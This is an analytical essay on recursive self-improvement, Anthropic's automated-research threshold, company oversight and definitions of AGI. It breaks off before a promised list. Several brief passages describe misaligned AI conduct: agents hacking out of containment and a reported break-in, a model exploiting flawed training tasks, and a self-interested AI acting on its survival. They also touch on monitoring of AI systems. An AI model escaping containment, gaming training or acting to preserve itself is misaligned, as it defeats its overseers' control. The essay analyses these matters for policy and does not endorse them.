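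Salvaggio traces much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check for correctness scores the model's answers. He accepts that these gains are real but denies that they show progress in the other abilities a model would need to improve itself without limit. He also expects a closed loop to go wrong because copies of one model, all with the same training, would converge on the same few ideas, much as a microphone that picks up its own speaker produces a howl. He reads the shadow evaluations as an example of this convergence.

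Scribner reports that other critics see the milestone mainly as coding automation, which sounds like a productivity tool. The term "recursive self-improvement" is associated with I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, so people who hear that it has begun may think the explosion has begun too. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and that this would lead by 2030 or earlier to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field. Getting from the first prediction to the second requires evidence that skill in AI research carries over to medicine, law and everything else, but the word "recursive" can make that evidence seem unnecessary.

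The terms "AGI" and "AI" can mislead in similar ways. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about what intelligence and generality are, so the meaning of "AGI" is disputed on both counts. Bender says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, match photographs of faces, recommend films and write text. One program's success can make the others look more capable than they are.

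These critics are right about the terminology, but the best reply doesn't depend on it. AI research could speed up even if no machine has a "self" that it improves. A company made up of people and models could build better models, use those to work faster, and build the next ones sooner. METR's finding that progress has sped up at Anthropic, a company full of human researchers, is consistent with this. There is also some evidence that the automation extends beyond writing code. Scribner cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct, though outsiders cannot easily check this. The claim that such a loop will accelerate out of control and Salvaggio's expectation that it will degrade into noise are both forecasts.

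### Who gains from talk of danger?

Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. In the 1950s, John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would tie their varied projects together and appeal to a funder.

More money is at stake now. Salvaggio published his essay just before Anthropic's initial public offering, in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. Investors will pay more for a company if they believe its product will soon be able to improve itself. Salvaggio adds that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. He also says that Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful from METR's published report, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

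Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, accuses journalists and researchers of uncritically accepting the industry's story after the July break-in. He thinks they took the break-in as proof that the agents were dangerously powerful, when OpenAI had simply failed to restrict them. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, writes in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction scenarios of machines turning on humanity mainly express fear and do not lead to realistic policy.

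Those who want urgent action can answer that people without a stake in AI sales say similar things. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the break-in and says it accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Moody considers the word "rogue" misleading, but he still found the details of the incidents worrying. Jacob Coxon gave his warning as he was leaving Anthropic. Even Butterick finds it plausible that AI agents could hack their way out of containment, and he thinks a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from a malevolent machine.

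This reply refutes the claim that the alarm is *only* marketing, but evidence about who is speaking doesn't show that the alarm is correct. Independent people can share a mistaken idea, especially if they know each other and read the same things, and people who take no company money can still have other ties. Salvaggio's complaint about the missing evidence also still stands, because nobody outside Anthropic can check what it withheld.

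But the commercial motive doesn't show that the danger is small. Companies can profit from warning about real dangers, as burglar alarm companies do. It makes sense to give less weight to what the AI companies assert and more to what outsiders can examine.

### The cost of overreacting

If the alarm is exaggerated, acting on it could do serious damage. Kapoor and Narayanan describe government action as "extraordinary" to the degree that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think such action needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has, but they don't rule it out.

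The most obvious drawback of restricting AI is losing the benefits it would have brought. A restriction could delay new medicines and slow research in fields unrelated to the danger. It would also make some safety work harder. If developers train their models to refuse to search for software flaws, a power company loses a way to check its own systems, while a determined attacker can train a separate model to find those flaws.

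Kapoor and Narayanan worry even more about concentrated power. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Governments could enforce similar limits on nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish, and tighten these rules as AI became cheaper to build. A few approved companies would then supply everyone else, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products.

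Frightened lawmakers also tend to write bad laws. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later backed down, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. A ban on "superintelligence" could do similar damage if its definition covered useful systems that nobody meant to forbid.

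Narayanan and Kapoor reject weighing these costs against the risk, as in the earlier example of a two-year delay, partly because they regard the probabilities as guesses. They add that nobody can be sure whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, since nonproliferation might make a catastrophe more likely. They prefer policies that would be useful whichever side turns out to be right, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

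People who want urgent action can accept much of this. Amodei's embedded evaluators would also report incidents, and slowing the leading companies for a time is different from deciding who may own AI. But they also have two stronger replies. The first is that resilience means recovering from harm, which is impossible after extinction. The logic can't be disputed, but its weight in practice depends on a forecast that extinction is a real possibility.

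The other is that societies are bad at resilience. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones, and that society has lost its ability to absorb the resulting shocks. Their examples, such as social media and junk food, are disputable. Kapoor and Narayanan support the point better. They explain that resilience has received little attention because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at any of these.

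The defense that Kapoor and colleagues prefer takes time to build, and they grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time." Kapoor and Narayanan object that restricting access to AI would gain a few months at most before other developers caught up. Whether a slowdown could gain longer depends on how many developers, in how many countries, agreed to it.

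## The case for acting at measured thresholds

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree in advance on when to take precautions. Supporters of the third position want companies and governments to choose a measure, such as how much a model helps a novice build a weapon or how fast models are improving, and to set a level at which a specific precaution takes effect.

A town on a river might decide to evacuate whenever the water reaches five meters. Its residents don't have to agree on what "flood" means, and those who expect the water to stay low can accept the rule because they don't expect to have to evacuate.

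Several AI companies have written rules of this kind into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company can apply this threshold without deciding whether a model is an AGI. The precautions at that level include programs that screen for dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and tighter security.

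Acting at measured thresholds removes the problem of definition, but people still have to choose what to measure, set the level, decide when a model has reached it, and judge whether the precaution is strong enough. No instrument measures a standard such as "significantly help" the way a gauge measures a river's height. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead.

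### Twice the usual rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest to a measured substitute for the term "recursive self-improvement." Anthropic writes that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement." The current wording took effect on July 8, 2026, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. That version was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

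Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
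3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, so its effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. To double its rate of progress, the company would need growth of about 81 times (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling the yearly growth factor from 9 to 18 would raise the rate to only about 1.3 times normal (log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.3).

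The new rate has to be double each of two baselines. The first is the fastest rate that Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Researchers can estimate it by plotting the models' scores on a capabilities index (a single score combining many benchmarks) against their dates and comparing the earlier and later slopes. They still have to decide when AI's help became significant.

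The second baseline is the rate of progress Anthropic would now expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose easy ideas ran out and the rate would have halved without AI, but AI tools kept it steady. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July that this would not count, because a trend in which AI only offsets other slowdowns might continue without ever accelerating.

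The condition about causes is hard to check because nobody can rerun the year without AI. Evaluators can check how much the company's staff and computing power grew, and they can ask researchers how much faster they work. But Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling progress. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for a computer to run the experiment. The word "plausible" makes the condition about causes fairly easy to meet, so uncertainty about the cause tends to favor precaution. The last condition is a forecast, which no measurement of past models can settle.

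### What happens at the threshold

Anthropic plans to take these precautions when it reaches the threshold:

- It will carry out ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems.
- It will test its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings.
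- It will get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward program combined.
- It will publish its progress in regular risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, at this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals and says they are "not hard commitments."

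Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to stop training models. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. They would require a developer to argue convincingly that even a powerful state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that even its own chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But Anthropic will not promise to meet that standard on its own. It commits to delaying development to meet the standard if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, it commits to delaying, if necessary, until its safety matches theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

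Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule that it would stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that when one careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a serious argument, but reaching a threshold now leads only to closer inspection, which is much less than advocates of a halt want.

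OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds elsewhere. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described two levels of self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI planned to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set one level at a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates, without giving a figure. It set another at AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

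A company whose progress had tripled could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning than OpenAI's, but the consequences of crossing it are less severe. OpenAI's leaves less time to act because a company moving at five times its old speed would make what used to be five months of progress if it took a month to notice.

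### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction.

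Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR read the private version before concluding in its November 5 review that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold while posing little catastrophic risk. It calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." METR was right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. Still, most of the relevant researchers at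 both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

By then Anthropic was revising its account in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. Yet in a document dated November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

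Cotra had concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She relied on METR's separate assessment of acceleration at the company and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

These judgments conflict less than they seem to. METR's review was about July, Cotra was reading evidence that ran to October, and Anthropic based its decision partly on models it had yet to release. The policy allows this with the words "observe or expect." Including expectations makes sense because faster research shows up in a benchmark trend only after it has happened, but an expectation is hard for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

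The threshold narrowed the argument to whether a ratio was slightly above or below two, in which month, and why. More data could settle much of that, but it can't settle what "AGI" means.

### Companies as their own judges

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. So the people who decide whether automated research has become too risky are also trying to develop it.

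Even an honest company can make mistakes in its own favor. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, partly based on a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR also objected that AI could add to the danger by speeding up research substantially, well before it automated all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

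Outside reviewers can catch such errors only if they see the evidence, and the public sees much less of it than reviewers do. For example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's acceleration study, and McCandlish conceded that outsiders could not easily verify the study as a result. Brinsa reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details had commercial value and might help rival companies speed up. His second reason deserves some weight, because a safety report that sped up every other company would defeat its purpose. However, the public has to take the most important part on trust, because the redacted material includes forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's November 10 announcement rests on expectations of that kind.

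The tests are also saturating, which makes it harder to tell how close a model is to a threshold. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. But according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so METR stopped giving precise estimates beyond that length. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

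Benchmark saturation is one reason to track the rate of progress across many models rather than one model's score. But a capabilities index is built from benchmarks and needs new ones as the old ones saturate. Harder tasks are expensive to create, especially if evaluators want to time a skilled person doing work that takes weeks.

### Moving the threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In April it reworded the threshold, saying readers had pointed out that the language could be clearer. It revised the threshold again on July 8, one week before the date the August risk report covers.

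The July revision probably made little difference to the result, though its timing looks bad. The revision excluded cases in which overall progress is constant or slowing, and Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

Some revisions are clearly sensible. Anthropic once had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024 it demoted this to a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests, because it had concluded that these abilities did not call for stronger safeguards at the level it first chose. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI changes so quickly that a rule a company wrote years ago may no longer make sense, and that people should judge each revision on its merits. It says that changing good policies for bad reasons should be hard, but that companies should still be able to revise their policies without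 great difficulty.

This is a good defense of most revisions, but a company has the strongest motive to find merits in a revision when its commitment becomes hard to keep, which is also when the commitment matters most. Anthropic's board has to approve any change, and the company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see that a threshold has changed, but they can't prevent the change.

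### Outside auditors

The main proposed remedy is outside review of the company's judgment. Anthropic's policy requires it to choose reviewers with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. They receive a report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may publish any criticism, including of the redactions, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

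This review is required only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's November 10 announcement relied on future models, so on a literal reading the requirement might not apply until one of them arrives. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz noted this with disapproval in *Anthropic Risk Report*, though METR later reviewed parts of the August report anyway.

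METR's terms with Anthropic have improved over a few months. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. By November, METR had access to extensive private data and the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR still worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

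Auditors would find some thresholds easier to check than others. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder precautions. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, asks which configurations of AI development call for stronger safeguards. A rule about configurations might apply, for example, whenever AI agents can change training code without a person's approval. An auditor could verify that by inspecting the company's systems and would not need to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

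Auditors can determine whether a company has kept to its own threshold, but they cannot make it choose a stricter one or make its competitors stop at the same point. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

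## How researchers and companies define AGI and recursive self-improvement

A company that uses a measured threshold can take precautions without deciding what "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) means. But executives, forecasters and lawmakers still use both terms, and they have many definitions to choose from. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that one survey had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence about twenty years ago.

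Better evidence about an AI system does not always settle whether it is AGI. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

### Work, minds, levels and contracts

The best-known economic definition, from OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work." The word "most" is ambiguous. Suppose desk work takes up 40% of working hours and earns 60% of wages (the numbers are invented). A system that outperformed people at all desk work and nothing else would be AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours.

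An economic definition also has to specify which people the system must match or outperform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists several versions. One requires a system to handle most professions at least as well as a typical person. A much stricter one, from forecasting models, requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the looser standard years before the stricter one. Aguilera Briones adds that economic value is not a mental ability, since a system can displace workers because it is cheap.

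Other researchers define AGI by comparing AI with the human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) requires AI to match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Its coauthors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, so the definition has support from people who disagree about much else.

To make their definition of AGI testable, Hendrycks and colleagues borrow a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests. They divide intelligence into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score," and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI. Each domain is divided into smaller parts, so general knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each worth 2%. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than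 baking bread.

They gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
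| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. The total can hide a gap like this, since a future model could score 90% and still forget everything it learned on the job. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are more useful for illustrating the definition than for judging how close AI is to AGI now.

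Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and specialized professional knowledge out of their AGI score. They say the score measures human-level thinking and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. It doesn't measure danger either, since a model that is very good at breaking into computers can still lose points because it can't hear.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns skills it was not prepared for. By this definition, a high score on familiar tasks can reflect preparation more than intelligence. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra has since scored much higher on a newer version of the test, but the foundation that runs the test has not called the model AGI. Even with a precise test,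 someone has to decide what score is enough and whether the puzzles cover enough of what people mean by intelligence.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" defines AGI in levels instead of setting a single threshold. It rates a system's performance as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman, and rates its generality separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. It also has a separate scale for autonomy. "Competent" means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult. DeepMind rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI" and considered "Competent AGI" closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

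A graded scale lets people say that AI has made progress toward AGI without claiming that AGI has arrived. But the levels depend on comparisons with human performance, and somebody has to choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones points out that DeepMind described what a suitable set of tests would need but didn't provide one.

Contracts take a different approach because the parties mainly need a way to decide whether AGI has been reached. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major investors, announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel's decision can settle a dispute between the two companies, but others don't have to accept its use of the term. The companies can also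 change their agreement if both want to.

### Can one sentence define AGI?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no single-sentence definition can work, and goes through three popular attempts.

Defining AGI as "human-level intelligence" fails because human abilities vary widely from person to person and suit a particular environment. People understand everyday conversation easily but struggle with arithmetic on large numbers, so it is unclear why their mix of abilities should count as general.

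Defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem fails because some problems can't be solved by any computer. For example, no program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop running. The definition could exclude impossible problems, but it would then depend mostly on which problems were left.

Defining AGI as the ability to learn anything conflicts with a mathematical result called "no free lunch", which shows that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others, so any good learner is good at learning only a particular range of things.

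Majumdar therefore treats AGI as a relation between a system and its circumstances. Anyone who claims that a system is an AGI has to specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much time and computing power the system may use. The system then has to meet nine conditions, including adapting to new tasks, coping with small disturbances and knowing how confident to be. The condition for breadth looks like this:

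P(score ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

The system must have a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of reaching the passing score *θ* on a task drawn at random from the chosen mix. Here *δ* is the highest failure rate the definition allows.

If the definition allows failure on up to 10% of tasks, a system that passes 95% of them qualifies. But if a task that the system always fails replaces one-tenth of the mix, the same system passes only 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the tasks and no longer qualifies.

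Majumdar claims that even an arbitrarily small change in the mix can have this effect, but the proof does not show this. In this example, the change has to affect more than about 5% of the mix, or more than 10% if the system had never failed on the original tasks. A claim that a system is an AGI is therefore less fragile than Majumdar suggests, as long as the person making it specifies the tasks.

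The argument works better against slogans than against the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which starts with one sentence but then specifies what to test and how to score it. Majumdar's conclusion supports definitions of that kind, even if people dislike the particular tasks.

Majumdar also argues that no computer program can reliably determine, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI, and that a system which had to certify its own generality to improve itself would face an impossible task. But a company can improve its AI without such a certificate. It can test two models on a thousand tasks and keep the better one, relying on evidence rather than proof, as engineers usually do.

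Aguilera Briones makes a more practical proposal to settle the definition before judging whether a system meets it. Judges would first check whether people could turn the definition into a test that a system might fail. They would also check whether it requires breadth, how clearly it deals with autonomy, whom it compares the system with, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. A separate audit would record who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it.

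Aguilera Briones tested several definitions on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition for which good performance on a chosen set of tasks is enough. It failed under Chollet's definition and under the ten-domain definition, which requires the whole range of abilities. The systems ranked below "Competent" on DeepMind's scale, and the claim couldn't be judged under the economic definition without evidence about how much labor AI could replace. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it refers to a well-educated adult without requiring an adult's breadth of ability.

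The exercise is useful, but Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone, and other people might rate them differently. The procedure shows what each definition commits people to, but not which one is correct.

Aguilera Briones sensibly limits the proposal to cases where something depends on AGI itself, such as an announcement that it has arrived, a regulatory trigger or a contractual right. People need to settle the definition first in those cases, but researchers can study how AI systems behave and what risks they pose without waiting for an agreed definition.

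### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The argument behind RSI is older than the current companies. Salvaggio quotes I. J. Good's reasoning from 1965, which has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

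The third step follows from the first two, which are nearly true by definition. The fourth doesn't follow, because further improvements might get harder and harder to make as the machines get better. Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is about how the world works, so it needs evidence.

Good's machine also surpasses people at everything before it starts improving machines. Companies now describe the opposite order, in which AI that is good at AI research helps produce AI that is good at everything. A model could therefore contribute to the process the companies describe while being far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

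The word "self" is also ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "easy" from "hard" recursive self-improvement (RSI). In easy RSI, AI systems replace the human researchers who develop AI, and then develop better AI. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be an example. In hard RSI, a system changes its own design and becomes more efficient while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. This would happen if GPT-5 turned itself into something better without losing any of the information it held.

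The post argues that with easy RSI, each system creates a successor whose goals might differ from its own. A system that cared about its survival would therefore have reason to help people slow AI development until someone had solved alignment. With hard RSI there is no successor, so the post concludes that there is no danger of misalignment. That conclusion is too strong, because a system that preserves its goals perfectly will also preserve bad ones, and people would then face the same misaligned system with greater abilities.

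Some replies question the distinction. One commenter sees a continuum and notes that some people already count Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as early, partial RSI because it writes most of the code that improves it. Another asks how a new version of a system differs from a successor. The post's answer depends on whether memories and goals stay the same, which would be hard to check in practice.

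Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves "true RSI" for systems that understand their own workings well enough to change them directly. Such a system might notice that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it. A system without that understanding might notice the same problem but not know how to fix it. It would have to train another model without knowing how it would turn out, and the new model might learn to exploit flaws in the training tasks instead of learning the intended skills. Lermen therefore expects the two processes to behave very differently, with much faster feedback when a system changes itself directly.

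Companies mostly have the easy sense in mind. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for AI "designing and developing its own successor" with full autonomy. It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results, or AI takes over development completely. Only the third is RSI on this definition. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for the second, where it expects a company of 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That could change the world enormously without any RSI in Anthropic's sense.

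OpenAI uses the term more loosely. It wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That sounds more dramatic than Anthropic's view that RSI has not arrived, but both statements could describe the same level of progress, since early signs of RSI can appear before RSI itself. The same article reports that AI was writing about 80% of the code at both companies.

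The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two terms to avoid this confusion. Its *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, defines "AI R&D automation" as the growing delegation of research work to AI. It says people often use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean full automation, when nobody needs to intervene. It says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so at present there is automation without RSI.

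Academic researchers use "recursive self-improvement" for a much wider range of work. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them by what the system improves. In 393 papers, a system improves its behavior while in use, for instance by revising its answers. Another 340 cover systems that help train themselves, 318 cover improving the methods that evaluate AI, and 139 cover AI that carries out AI research. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

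Chen, Wang and Qu also classify systems by how closed the loop is. At the open end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, an automatic test approves changes, while people check the outcomes and control what the company releases. At the closed end, the system makes, tests and adopts its own changes without human review.

Chen, Wang and Qu's main distinction is between "bounded self-refinement" and "open-ended" RSI. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed standard that it does not control, like a student who keeps revising for the same exam. In open-ended RSI, the system can also change the standard, as if the student could rewrite the exam. They found that nearly all the papers in their sample described bounded self-refinement. The sample can't show how common open-ended work is inside AI companies, which don't publish everything they do.

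This definition and Anthropic's can classify the same system differently. Suppose an AI system built its successor with no human help, but people had written the fixed test used to judge whether the successor was better. Anthropic could call that RSI because the AI did all the development. Chen, Wang and Qu would still call it bounded because the AI could not change the standard of success.

A system can also get better without getting better at *improving*. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses this distinction to examine 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Suppose an AI "improver" raises a model's score from 50 to 60, and a revised improver then raises it from 60 to 65. The model is better, but the improver might not be, since the second gain was smaller. That could be because the revised improver is worse or because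 higher scores are harder to raise.

Researchers can test whether a revised improver is better than the original by giving both the same model, say one that scores 50, and the same computing budget. If the original raises the score to 60 and the revised one raises it to 63, the revised improver is better. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four compared an earlier and a later one from identical starting points on a matched budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't show that the other 22 claims are false. But "recursive" means that the process of improvement itself improves, and most of these studies didn't measure that in a way that could isolate it.

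The Institute for Security and Technology wants guidance that developers could apply. Jackson, its director for AI security research, separates routine AI development from "true" RSI. The institute's work concerns systems *capable* of RSI, so a laboratory could need oversight before it lets a system use that ability. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like."

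### One laboratory, ten definitions

Consider a laboratory where AI writes most of the code and runs the experiments, while people choose the goals. Anthropic was already close to this in May 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase. Here is how the laboratory fares under the main definitions:

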